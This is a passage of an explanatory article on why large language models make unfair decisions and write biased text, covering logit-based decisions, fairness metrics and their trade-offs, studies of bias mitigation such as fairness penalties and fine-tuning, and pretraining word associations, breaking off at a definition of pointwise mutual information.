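# Why large language models make unfair predictions, and how biased decisions relate to biased text

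## Unfair predictions, and how a language model makes a prediction

A large language model is a program that estimates which word is likely to come next, given the words so far. Employers use these models to screen job applicants, lenders to assess loans, and schools to grade essays. In each case, a prediction about text becomes a judgement about a person, and that judgement sometimes changes when only the person's apparent race or gender changes. *Decision bias* is a difference between groups in the labels, scores or choices a model gives, while *text bias* is a difference between groups in the content, tone or quality of the free text it writes.

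Suppose an employer gives a language model the same résumé twice, once under the name Emily Walker and once under the name Ryan Allen. Each time, the employer asks for a yes or no on whether to interview the applicant, and for a short written assessment. The model answers "Yes" both times, but its assessments describe Emily as warm and supportive and Ryan as a natural leader. The model could instead answer "No" for only one applicant and write two assessments that no reader could tell apart. Does a difference in the assessments imply a difference in the decisions, or the reverse?

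Experiments have turned up something close to both patterns. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, built 8,373 pairs from real mortgage applications and gave them to four small open models. The two versions in a pair had the same finances and differed only in the neighbourhood: one had a large minority population and the other was mostly White, with a similar income level. One model, Mistral-7B, denied the two versions at nearly the same rate. Its reasons were another matter. Where it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it cited "Other" for 51.3% of the original versions and 7.7% of the White-neighbourhood versions. "Other" is the vaguest of nine standard codes, and it leaves an applicant with nothing to correct or dispute. (The codes come from a fixed list, so they are not quite free text.)

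In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) changed only the name, title and pronouns on 300 résumés. When the model DeepSeek played an ordinary recruiter, the male version raised its salary estimate by $1,208, or about 1.5%. The swap made no detectable difference to the share of warm or assertive adjectives in DeepSeek's written recommendations, though these two measures could easily miss other differences in wording.

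### From a prompt to a yes or no

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It reads the prompt and computes a score, the *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results. For a yes/no question only two tokens matter, and the arithmetic reduces to the difference between their logits, the *margin*:

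m = logit("Yes") − logit("No")

probability of "Yes" = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

A positive margin makes "Yes" the more probable answer, and a negative margin makes it "No".

Researchers can read the decision directly from these numbers. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, asked Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, to approve or deny mortgages. They blocked every token except "A" for approve and "B" for deny, and measured the model's confidence by the margin between the two. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic, in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, did not block the other tokens. They divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", after checking that the two together made up more than 99% of the total on average. "Yes" and "yes" are different tokens, so *TabSHAP* (2026)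 adds up the probabilities of each label's variants before comparing the labels. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and for one of these *System1-Arena* (2026) reads the label probabilities only after the reasoning has ended.

The alternative is to let the model write its reply and then search the text for the expected word. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) points out that this is simple but yields no probability, so nobody can adjust the cutoff afterwards. The two methods can also give different results. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared them on opinion survey questions and found that they disagreed in 66% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model, partly because it refused to answer or opened with a word like "Sure". For the largest Llama 2 model, they disagreed in 13% of cases. These models are old,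 but anyone who audits a model by its logits still has to show that the written answers match them.

A language model writes an assessment the same way it makes a decision. It computes logits, picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats until the text is finished. A yes/no answer involves one such choice, while an assessment of a hundred words involves more than a hundred, and each choice affects the ones after it. A small shift in the logits therefore has many more chances to change the text than to change a decision, although it may change nothing that a reader would notice.

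### The threshold effect

Suppose changing the name lowers the margin by 0.2 for every applicant. The table shows the effect on a borderline applicant and a strong one.

| Applicant | Margin | Probability of "Yes" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline, first name | 0.1 | 52.5% | Yes |
| Borderline, second name | −0.1 | 47.5% | No |
| Strong, first name | 3.0 | 95.3% | Yes |
| Strong, second name | 2.8 | 94.3% | Yes |

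The internal shift is identical in the two cases. It reverses the decision for the borderline applicant, but it moves the strong applicant's probability by only one percentage point, which doesn't change the decision. An auditor who sees only decisions would report bias in the first case and none in the second.

In a pool of applicants, a drop of 0.2 changes the decision only for people whose margin started between 0 and 0.2. If 40 applicants in 1,000 fall in that band, the second name lowers the group's approval rate by four percentage points. If the pool is stronger and nobody falls in the band, the same model with the same shift produces no gap. A finding of equal decisions therefore depends partly on who applied.

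Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, show that a model's score for a résumé can change considerably while its yes/no decision stays the same. They varied qualifications, not group signals. When they removed three required qualifications from a résumé for a software engineering job, the average score from the model MiniMax-M3 fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100. Adding three preferred qualifications raised the score to 81.2. The model shortlisted every version every time. Across all the résumés in the study, a cutoff of 53 best reproduced MiniMax-M3's yes/no decisions, and even the weakened résumé scored above that.

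Sometimes a model makes the same decision for every candidate. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested nine open models on résumés that met every mandatory requirement of the job. Most of the models shortlisted everyone, so there was no gap in their decisions to measure. The scores were also close, with any common difference between minority candidates and their Anglo counterparts below 0.13 points out of 100. A uniform "Yes" can therefore hide a shift in the model, but it is not evidence of one.

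One remedy is to measure the shift on a scale that does not compress changes near 0% and 100%. Tamkin and colleagues convert each probability *p* into log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which equals the margin for a simple yes/no choice. On their scale, a group difference of 1.0 would raise a probability of 50% to 73%, but would raise one of 95.3% only to 98.2%.

### Where the logits come from

In *pretraining*, developers have the model predict each next token in very large collections of text. The penalty for a prediction is the *cross-entropy loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 50% gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 95% gives 0.05. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to lower the average penalty. The resulting *pretrained model* has learned grammar and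 facts, along with whatever links the text contained between groups and occupations, traits or crimes. *Association bias* is such a link when researchers measure it in the model's word probabilities or embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words) rather than in a practical task.

In the next stage, *post-training*, developers train the model further on instructions, demonstrations of good answers, and human or automated preferences between answers. This produces an *instruction-tuned model*, which is what most people use. Post-training matters a good deal for decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann report that the pretrained version of Gemma-3-12B approved every mortgage application, whatever the credit risk, because its logit for "A" was always higher than its logit for "B". They suspect that "A" is the more common token in the pretraining text. The instruction-tuned version approved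 more people as credit scores rose. The pretrained version approved all groups at the same rate, but only because it approved everyone and so was not making a decision in any useful sense.

The model processes text through a stack of *layers*, 48 in Gemma-3-12B. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token, mixes in information from earlier tokens, and passes an updated list to the next layer. The numbers for the final token of a loan prompt can carry information about the applicant's name, income and credit score. The model computes the logits from the last layer's numbers for that token.

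The list of numbers at a given layer and token is called an *activation*. Researchers can record an open model's activations for two versions of an application and subtract one from the other. Averaging these differences over many pairs gives a *demographic direction*, along which inputs about two groups differ inside the model. Researchers can use it to look for a group difference that doesn't affect the decision. They can also add the direction to the activations while the model runs, which is called *steering*, and see whether the answer changes.

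### Measures of fairness

People study these gaps because they can cause harm. The UK government guidance *LLM Bias* separates *allocational* harm, where a model influences who gets a job, a loan or medical care, from *representational* harm, where it portrays a group negatively or leaves it out. Decision bias leads most directly to allocational harm and text bias to representational harm, but text bias can also lead to allocational harm if someone making a hiring decision relies on a biased description of an applicant. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found that when models summarised résumés, differences in framing tied to the applicant's name made later hiring judgements less stable.

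Decisions have standard measures of fairness. D = 1 means a favourable decision, Y = 1 means the person is in fact qualified, S is the model's score as a probability, and G is the person's group, *a* or *b*.

- The demographic parity gap is the difference in the rate of favourable decisions: P(D = 1 | G = a) − P(D = 1 | G = b).
- The equal opportunity gap is the same difference among qualified people only: P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) − P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = b).
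- Equalized odds holds when qualified people have the same approval rate in both groups and unqualified people do too: P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 1 and y = 0.
- Group calibration holds when a score means the same thing in every group, so that people with a score of 70% turn out to be qualified 70% of the time: P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b) = s, for every score s.

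For example, suppose each group has 100 applicants, with 60 qualified in group *a* and 40 in group *b*. A model approves 80% of the qualified people and 10% of the unqualified people in both groups. It therefore approves 52 people in group *a* and 38 in group *b*. The demographic parity gap is 14 percentage points, but the equal opportunity gap is zero and equalized odds holds. Whether the model passes depends on the measure, and some of these measures can directly conflict.

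Three of the four measures require knowing who is really qualified, and for invented applicants there is usually no such fact. A *matched-pair test* avoids this problem by comparing a model's outputs on two inputs that differ only in a group signal, such as a name. Both applicants are equally qualified by design, so the auditor needs no record of who would have done the job well. The method comes from field experiments in which economists sent employers fictitious applications. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applies it to language models, using 6,007 real job postings and four pairs of candidates for each. The candidates in each pair are alike in education, work history, age and gender but have different names.

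In a matched-pair test, the gap in approval rates depends only on the pairs in which the two applicants get different decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann ran 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications through the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B. In 12 pairs the model approved only the applicant with a typically White name, and in 10 only the applicant with a typically Black name. The gap is (12 − 10) / 1,500, or 0.13 percentage points, which is well within what chance could produce. But the name changed the decision in all 22 pairs. These changes nearly cancel out in measures of group fairness, which compare averages, though each one is a failure of individual fairness, which requires similar treatment of similar people.

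### Two traditions, and what a gap can show

Research on the problem follows two traditions, which Doan, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Fairness in Large Language Models in Three Hours*. One applies fairness measures built for ordinary classifiers to a language model's decisions, and typically tries to reduce unfairness with a *fairness penalty*, a term in the training loss that grows with the gap between groups. The other studies the text that models write. Doan and colleagues give the example of two recommendation letters, one calling a fictitious Kelly "warm and amiable" and the other calling Joseph a "natural leader and role model". They argue that classification measures are inadequate for such text because a letter has no correct label and no approval rate. The software package *LangFair* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same division, with one set of metrics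 for classification and others for toxicity, stereotypes and differences between matched texts.

The traditions look for the cause of unfair decisions in different places. If the cause is a training objective that rewards accuracy and ignores groups, a better objective should fix the decisions, but there is no particular reason for the model's prose to change. If the cause is associations the model learned from text, they affect both its decisions and its prose, and a fix that changes only the decisions leaves those associations in place. Both explanations could be partly true.

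A measured gap between groups is not by itself proof of wrongful treatment. In an ordinary applicant pool, the groups may differ in relevant qualifications. Matched pairs rule out that explanation, but a name can also suggest income or education, and some models give different answers to the same prompt on different runs. Keita and colleagues therefore treat equal outputs as a baseline for measurement and don't assume that every departure from it is unfair. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) tests models with two questions about the same two candidates, one about the most likely outcome and one about what the outcome should be. A model that predicts an existing disparity may be accurate, but a model that recommends the disparity is making a judgment about what should happen.

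The choice of measure is harder to settle with data, because people disagree about which differences between applicants may justify different outcomes. Someone who accepts current qualifications as a fair basis for selection will look at the equal opportunity gap or at calibration, while someone who thinks past discrimination shaped those qualifications has a reason to look at demographic parity. Tamkin and colleagues met this disagreement when they tested Claude 2.0, Anthropic's model at the time, on 70 kinds of decision. Without corrective instructions, the model tended to favour women, non-binary people and non-white people over otherwise identical white men, and to disfavour people over 60. Whether a developer should remove the preference for historically disadvantaged groups depends on one's view of affirmative action. The researchers took no position on this, but offered prompts that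 companies and governments can use to reduce the effect.

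## Why training for accuracy does not produce equal treatment, and what a fairness penalty changes

Ordinary training does not use any of these fairness measures. It lowers a classifier's average error over a set of examples. The formula for that error has no term for a person's group, so any equality between groups in the classifier's decisions has to come from the data.

### What cross-entropy rewards

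Suppose a lender has N past applications. Each has a text xᵢ and a label yᵢ that records whether the borrower repaid. The cross-entropy loss for labels is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. Pretraining uses the same formula, with the next token in place of the label. For a text made of T tokens, w₁ to w_T, the loss is

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

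Both losses are lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data. To see why, take all the applicants whose files look the same to the model, and suppose that a fraction q of them repaid. If the model gives each of them a probability p of repaying, its average loss on them is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The derivative with respect to p is zero only at p = q. If 70% of these applicants repaid, the loss is 0.611 at a prediction of 70%. It rises to 0.693 at a prediction of 50% and to 0.765 at 90%. The same holds for predicting the next token. If "she" follows "the nurse said that" in 90% of cases in the training text, the loss is lowest when the model gives "she" a probability of 90%, whether that share reflects how many nurses are women or a stereotype in what people write.

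Pretraining on web text teaches a model different frequencies than training on loan labels does, though, because web text records what people chose to write about rather than what borrowers did. A pretrained model could therefore predict web text extremely well and still be wrong about how often a certain kind of applicant repays.

### Calibrated scores, unequal errors

A classifier whose loss is close to the minimum must be roughly calibrated in every group. Suppose it gives some people in one group a 70% chance of repaying, but only 60% of them repay. Lowering their scores to 60% would reduce the loss by 0.023 per person, so a classifier with many such errors cannot be close to the minimum.

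Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, turned this reasoning into a theorem. Their *calibration gap* is the average distance between a person's score and the actual rate of the outcome among people in the same group with the same score. Their *excess risk* is L(f) − L*, where L(f) is the expected loss of the score f, and L* is the loss of the best possible score that uses both the person's features and their group. They proved that

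calibration gap ≤ 4 √((L(f) − L*) / κ)

where κ is a constant that depends on the loss function. The result covers cross-entropy. Because of the square root, cutting the excess risk to a quarter only halves the bound. Liu and colleagues also showed that, in the worst case, no other learning method would produce substantially better calibration.

Error rates, however, must differ between groups when a score has low excess risk, the groups have different qualification rates, and nobody can predict perfectly who is qualified. Equally qualified people from different groups are then treated differently on average. This unavoidable difference grows with the gap in qualification rates and with the noise in the outcome.

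For example, suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and the model gives everyone a score of either 0.8 or 0.2. The scores are perfectly calibrated because, in both groups, 80% of people who score 0.8 are qualified, as are 20% of people who score 0.2. The employer selects everyone who scores above 0.5.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 0.8 | 500 | 200 |
| People with a score of 0.2 | 500 | 800 |
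| Qualified people | 500 | 320 |
| Selected people who are qualified | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Qualified people whom the employer selects | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 320 (50%) |
| Unqualified people whom the employer selects | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 680 (6%) |

A qualified person in group A has an 80% chance of selection, and a qualified person in group B has a 50% chance. The equal opportunity gap is 30 percentage points, although every score means the same thing in both groups. Half of B's qualified people have a score of 0.2 because most people who look like them on the available features are unqualified, so more training on the same features would not help them.

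Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in real data. They trained logistic regressions on the Adult dataset, which holds census information on 48,842 people, to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. As they added training examples, the share of people at a given score who earned that much differed less between groups, and for race this calibration gap approached zero. The difference in average scores between groups did not shrink among people on the same side of the $50,000 threshold. Leaving race and gender out of the features barely changed calibration, probably because the other features carry much of the same information.

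### Why the criteria conflict

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a score, however it is computed, can meet three fairness conditions at once only if prediction is perfect or both groups have the same *base rate*, which is the share of people in a group who are qualified. The conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score for qualified people in both groups, and the same average score for unqualified people in both groups.

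The core of the argument is short. Let μ be a group's base rate, u the average score of its qualified members, and v the average score of its unqualified members. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to μ, so

μu + (1 − μ)v = μ, which gives v = (1 − u) · μ / (1 − μ)

If two groups have different values of μ but the same u and v, the equation can hold for both only when u = 1 and v = 0, which is perfect prediction. In the example above, qualified people have an average score of 0.68 in group A and 0.50 in group B. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

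Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a similar result for yes/no decisions by studying COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Here a positive prediction is bad for the person. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, and PPV the share of its "high-risk" defendants who do. FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool wrongly labels high-risk, and FNR is the share of reoffenders whom it misses. These quantities always satisfy

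FPR = p / (1 − p) · (1 − PPV) / PPV · (1 − FNR)

In data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If the tool had the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate for both groups, its false positive rate would still be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

This equation helps to explain the dispute over COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica found that COMPAS was nearly twice as likely to label a Black non-reoffender high-risk as a white one, and concluded that the tool was biased. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Both findings were correct. Because the groups had such different base rates, a label that was equally accurate for both made some imbalance in the errors unavoidable.

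The results still allow a tool to have the same PPV and the same FNR in two groups, as long as its false positive rates differ. An employer who cares mainly about equal opportunity can therefore aim for that, and accept that unqualified applicants will be selected at different rates in the two groups.

### Where a prompted language model differs

Liu and colleagues' theorem has three conditions: the class of models must be rich enough, there must be enough training samples, and a person's group must be approximately predictable from the features. A large language model is rich enough, and résumés often reveal the person's group. But a model that is only prompted for a loan decision was never trained to minimise its loss on loans. Neither pretraining on web text nor post-training on preferred answers is designed to match its predictions to how often borrowers repay. Its excess risk on loans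 may therefore be high, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee of calibration.

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, tested how closely the scores of 17 language models match actual rates. They gave each model ten facts about each of 160,000 people from a US census survey and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000. They sorted the answers into ten bands by score and compared the average score in each band with the share of people in it who earned more than $50,000. When the models chose between two lettered answers, the average difference ranged from 0.14 to 0.63. A logistic regression trained on data from 1.5 million other people had an average difference of 0.03.

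Most of the models had enough relevant knowledge to rank people by likely income better than the logistic regression did, but their probabilities were wrong. Pretrained models gave nearly everyone a score around 0.5, while instruction-tuned models often gave scores near 0 or 1. The two versions of Llama 3 70B ranked people equally well, yet the pretrained one was underconfident by 0.07 on average and the instruction-tuned one was overconfident by 0.22. The format of the question also affected calibration, and asking GPT-4o mini for a numerical probability cut its calibration error from 0.24 to 0.05.

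In two models, the errors differed substantially by race. Among people with the same actual probability of a high income, the instruction-tuned versions of Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B scored Black people lower than Asian people, by an average of 0.17 and 0.13 respectively. Black people therefore needed a stronger profile to get a high-income prediction. The other models showed no gap of this size, and some pretrained models overestimated the incomes of Black people. These are old models, and newer ones may be better calibrated, but an auditor would have to test that for each task. If a developer fine-tunes a model on enough labelled outcomes from the same population, the theorem becomes relevant again.

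### Biased labels and small groups

Even a perfectly calibrated model reproduces the errors in its labels. Suppose 40% of the applicants in one group would do a job well, but past managers wrongly recorded a quarter of these people as failures. The success rate in the labels is 30%, and cross-entropy training leads the model to predict 30%. A calibration test compares the predictions with the same labels, so it can't detect these errors. Crime data has a similar weakness. Kleinberg and colleagues describe recidivism as future arrest, which depends on police attention as well as on what the person did.

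Training does little to correct errors on small groups because the loss is an average over people. In the earlier example, a score of 70% where 60% was correct raised the loss by 0.023 per affected person. If those people make up 4% of the data, the error raises the average loss by only 0.0009. *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025) describes this problem in a model that diagnoses glaucoma, an eye disease. Non-Hispanic patients were 90.3% of the data and Hispanic patients 4.3%. The larger group dominated the loss gradient, which determines how training adjusts the parameters, and ordinary fine-tuning tended to favour that group.

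Liu and colleagues' bound for a single group has the same feature:

calibration gap in group *a* ≤ 2 √((L(f) − L*) / (κ · P(G = a)))

The group's share of the population, P(G = a), is in the denominator of the bound. With the shares in the glaucoma data, the bound for the smaller group would be about 4.6 times as loose as the bound for the larger one. The bound only limits how bad the calibration could be, and the actual error may be smaller. If the same features predict the outcome equally well in both groups, what the model learns about the large group also improves its predictions for the small one.

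### Bias in Bios

One of the best-known demonstrations with text, *Bias in Bios*, predates today's language models. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. They removed the first sentence of each biography, which named the person's occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. The 28 occupations ranged from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406). The simplest classifier used only the presence or absence of each word. The second used averaged word embeddings, and the third was a recurrent neural network, an older design for processing text, trained with cross-entropy.

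Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. The simplest classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female surgeons. If a recruiter used it to find surgeons, only 11.6% of the real surgeons it found would be women. Training the next classifier on the recruiter's choices could lower that share again, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found in simulations that such imbalances grow with each round.

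The pattern was not limited to surgeons. The smaller the share of women in an occupation, the worse the classifiers recognised women in it compared with men, with a correlation between 0.82 and 0.86 depending on the classifier. A classifier that matches the frequencies in its training data would produce this result. Among biographies that mention hospitals and operations, those with "she" belong to surgeons less often than those with "he", so a classifier with low loss gives "surgeon" a lower probability when the biography contains "she". In a borderline case, another occupation, such as physician, then gets the highest probability.

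De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the effect of gender words by removing first names and swapping pronouns and titles, which changed between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predictions. They also trained classifiers on biographies with these words deleted. The gaps became smaller and overall accuracy stayed about the same, but the correlation between the gaps and the share of women in each occupation fell only to between 0.71 and 0.74. Other words still gave clues to gender. Some of the remaining gap could also reflect real differences, since men and women may specialise in different parts of an occupation or describe their work differently.

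### Adding a fairness penalty

The supervised remedy is to put the gap into the objective:

L_total = L_cross-entropy + λ · D

D measures a difference between groups on the training data, and λ sets how much it counts. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary training. A larger λ lets training reduce the difference further, even if prediction error increases. D has to change smoothly as the model's parameters change, and a count of yes/no decisions does not, so developers usually calculate D from the model's probabilities. For example, MinDiff measures the distance between two groups' distributions of predicted probabilities among people with the same true label.

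A penalty on the gap can have the unwelcome effect of favoring rejections in group A over selections in group B, as the two groups of 1,000 show. For simplicity, this example counts wrong decisions instead of using cross-entropy. The employer can shrink the 30-point gap by selecting some low scorers in B or rejecting some high scorers in A. Either change adds 0.6 expected errors for each person whose decision changes, because the chance of a wrong decision rises from 20% to 80%. But rejecting one high scorer in A lowers A's selection rate among qualified people by 0.16 percentage points, while selecting one low scorer in B raises B's rate by only 0.06 points.

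Rejecting more people closes the gap with fewer added errors than accepting more would. The employer would turn away about 188 high scorers in group A, of whom 150 are qualified, and nobody in group B would gain. The error rate would rise from 20% to about 26%. Philosophers call this *levelling down*. Not every penalty leads to it, but any penalty that depends only on the difference between groups carries the risk. The glaucoma study describes a similar pressure, in which the penalty pushes the probability of the correct diagnosis up in the group with the worst accuracy and down in the group with the best. A developer who reports only the gap would miss this, so each group's own rates are worth reporting too.

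There are three main alternatives to a penalty. *Reweighting* changes how much each training example counts. A common scheme gives each combination of group G and label Y the weight P(G) · P(Y) / P(G, Y). In the example, a qualified person in B would count 1.28 times and a qualified person in A 0.82 times, so that both groups have a base rate of 41% in the weighted data. This removes the conflict between the criteria in the training data, but the base rates in the real population have not changed, so the scores are no longer calibrated for that population.

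Training with a *constraint* minimises the loss while keeping the gap within a set limit, such as two percentage points. Tightening the limit has the same effect as increasing λ in a penalty. *Post-processing* adjusts the trained model's scores or decisions without changing the model itself, for example by using a different cutoff for each group. It is the easiest option to apply to a language model that the user cannot retrain.

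### Penalties and corrections on language models

Researchers at Google tried several of these methods on language models in *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (Atwood, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024). They used PaLM 2 S, a Google model from 2023, to classify online comments as toxic or harmless, and measured how often it wrongly flagged harmless comments that mentioned a particular group. The favourable outcome for a harmless comment is to stay online, so the difference in this rate between groups is a version of the equal opportunity gap. PaLM 2 S wrongly flagged comments about Muslims 1.89 times as often as comments about Christians, and comments about Jews 1.48 times as often.

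They then trained a logistic regression on the activations from the model's last layer, using labelled comments from a dataset with 405,130 training examples. It separated toxic from harmless comments better than the prompted model did, but its ratios were *higher*: 2.24 for comments about Muslims and 1.71 for comments about Jews. Training for accuracy had improved the classifier and increased the disparity for these two groups. (For some others, such as Asian people, the classifier was less likely to flag a harmless comment than for the comparison group.)

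Next, Atwood and colleagues added a MinDiff penalty to the logistic regression and retrained it with different values of λ. Each value gives one point on a curve that shows how much accuracy the classifier loses for a given reduction in the gap. They could reduce the gap considerably without a large loss of accuracy. They also tried a post-processing method, in which a second model learns a correction to the first model's logits. Its trade-off was generally somewhat worse, but it also worked on the prompted model, where a training penalty cannot be used because prompting involves no training.

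Asking the model to be fair did not work well. Atwood and colleagues added instructions such as "Please be as fair as possible when making a decision", some of which named the religious group. The false positive rates for comments about Muslims and Jews remained about 40% higher than for comments about Christians. This isn't very surprising, because the model judges one comment at a time, and an equal error rate is a property of thousands of judgements together. However, they tested only a few prompts, and newer models may follow such instructions better.

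In a final experiment, the researchers trained a correction on the outputs of PaLM 2 S and applied it to the larger PaLM 2 L. The correction used a separate, much smaller embedding model to represent each comment, so it needed only the logits from PaLM 2 L. It still reduced the gap, but it lowered accuracy more than it had on PaLM 2 S. The two models probably make similar mistakes on similar comments. They come from the same family, so the experiment doesn't show that a correction would transfer between models from different companies.

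Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, developed a method for commercial models whose users can see only the output probabilities. They ask the model which label is correct for each person and which group the person probably belongs to. They adjust the probabilities to fit a set of labelled examples, then train a small fair classifier on the adjusted probabilities. They ask about group because the most accurate classifier that meets a fairness criterion depends on how likely each combination of group and label is for a given person.

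The method works best when labelled data is scarce. On the Adult dataset, with fewer than 1,000 training examples, it balanced accuracy and fairness better than fair classifiers trained on the model's embeddings or on the original data. With more examples, it stopped improving and the other classifiers overtook it. Asking about the person's group made little difference on Bias in Bios, where the occupation probabilities alone identified a person's gender with 88% accuracy.

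Gregio, Pons and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Fairness in LLMs Through Testing-Time Adversaries*, proposed a simpler correction that needs no labels or training. They ask the model whether a defendant will reoffend, then ask again with the defendant's race changed. If too few of the new answers match the original answer, they reverse the original. On Llama 3 8B, this improved measures of group fairness by up to 27 percentage points. Some of their prompts contained deliberately biased examples, so part of the improvement may come from undoing bias that the prompts introduced. A model whose answers don't change with the defendant's race could also still have unequal error rates across races, because the groups differ in other features, such as the number of earlier charges.

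### Fine-tuned language models and traditional classifiers

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bears on whether to use a language model for such decisions at all. It compares language models with traditional classifiers on three datasets, which cover income, reoffending and credit card default. It tests eight traditional methods for reducing bias on standard classifiers such as logistic regression and random forests. For language models, it tests eight methods of *in-context learning*, in which the prompt includes labelled examples (16 in this study) and the model's parameters stay the same. It also tests GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning on the full training data, both in its original form and processed with traditional methods for removing bias.

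Fine-tuning was significantly fairer than in-context learning in 13 of 18 comparisons (72.2%), and it predicted better in 79.2% of the performance comparisons. It was not significantly fairer than the traditional methods in any of the 18 comparisons, and it predicted better than they did in 37.5% of the performance comparisons. The traditional methods were fairer than in-context learning in 72.2% of comparisons, coincidentally the same share as fine-tuning. Fine-tuning cost an average of $8.32 and took about an hour for each task and method, which is cheap but more than a logistic regression needs.

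Fine-tuning for accuracy isn't enough to produce equal treatment. On the COMPAS data, GPT-4o-mini with ordinary fine-tuning predicted reoffending slightly better than the traditional classifiers without any bias reduction. Its F1 score, which combines two measures of accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.670, compared with 0.641 for the classifiers. But its equal opportunity gap between racial groups was 62 percentage points, compared with 24. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on data in which they had weakened the correlation between race and the label. The gap fell to 5 points, while the F1 score fell only to 0.664.

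Other reductions lowered accuracy more. On the Adult data, one method cut the demographic parity gap between men and women from 17 points to 2, but accuracy fell from 87% to 79%. Since about three quarters of the people in this dataset have low incomes, a model that predicted a low income for everyone would have an accuracy of about 75% and no gap.

Earlier studies had reported more encouraging results for language models. Li and colleagues found that these studies often used artificially balanced test sets, with equal numbers of people for each combination of group and label. This gives every group the same base rate, one of the two situations in which Kleinberg and colleagues' fairness conditions are compatible. When Li and colleagues replaced a balanced sample of the Adult data with a random one, the average demographic parity gap more than doubled. An employer's applicants are unlikely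 to be balanced this way.

Li and colleagues also repeated the in-context tests on the Adult data with four stronger models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Traditional methods were still significantly better in 82.1% of the comparisons, which covered both fairness and predictive performance. The researchers did not fine-tune these models, and better ones have appeared since. All of the data came from tables with a few columns, where traditional classifiers are strong. Language models have a larger advantage on text such as résumés or essays, so the result may not hold there.

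The language model studies by Atwood, Xian, Gregio, Li and their colleagues measured labels or the probabilities behind them, and did not examine what a corrected model writes. A logistic regression on a model's activations, or an adjustment to its scores, leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the model would write the same recommendation letter as before. Fine-tuning changes parameters that the model also uses to write, so the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini with the 5-point gap might describe Black and white defendants more evenly than the version with the 62-point gap, but Li and colleagues tested only its predictions. Xian and colleagues consider it unresolved whether reducing social bias in a model's text would make its classifications fairer, because group fairness also depends on the data for each task.

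## Associations learned from pretraining text

A language model learns which words tend to appear near "nurse", "engineer" or "Muslim" in a large part of the web before a developer adds a fairness penalty or writes a prompt. These associations are the obvious candidate for what causes both biased decisions and biased text.

### From counts to probabilities

Suppose a small corpus contains 400 sentences in which a pronoun follows "The nurse said that" or "The engineer said that".

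| Sentence begins | "she" | "he" | Share of "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The nurse said that" | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| "The engineer said that" | 120 | 180 | 40% |

The last column is a *conditional probability*, the chance of "she" given the words before it. Before training, the model gives "she" and "he" about the same logit, so "she" has a probability of about 50% (ignoring all other words). During training, each sentence with "she" raises its logit relative to that of "he", and each sentence with "he" lowers it. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when probabilities match frequencies, so the model ends up giving "she" a probability of 80% after "nurse" and 40% after "engineer".

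A real model processes "nurse", "midwife" and "carer" with the same parameters rather than storing a separate number for each occupation, so training on sentences about one affects predictions about the others. The model also uses the rest of the context, and a name earlier in the paragraph can easily outweigh the occupation.

To compare a corpus with a model, researchers often use *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), which measures how much more often two words appear together than they would by chance:

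PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) · P(v))]

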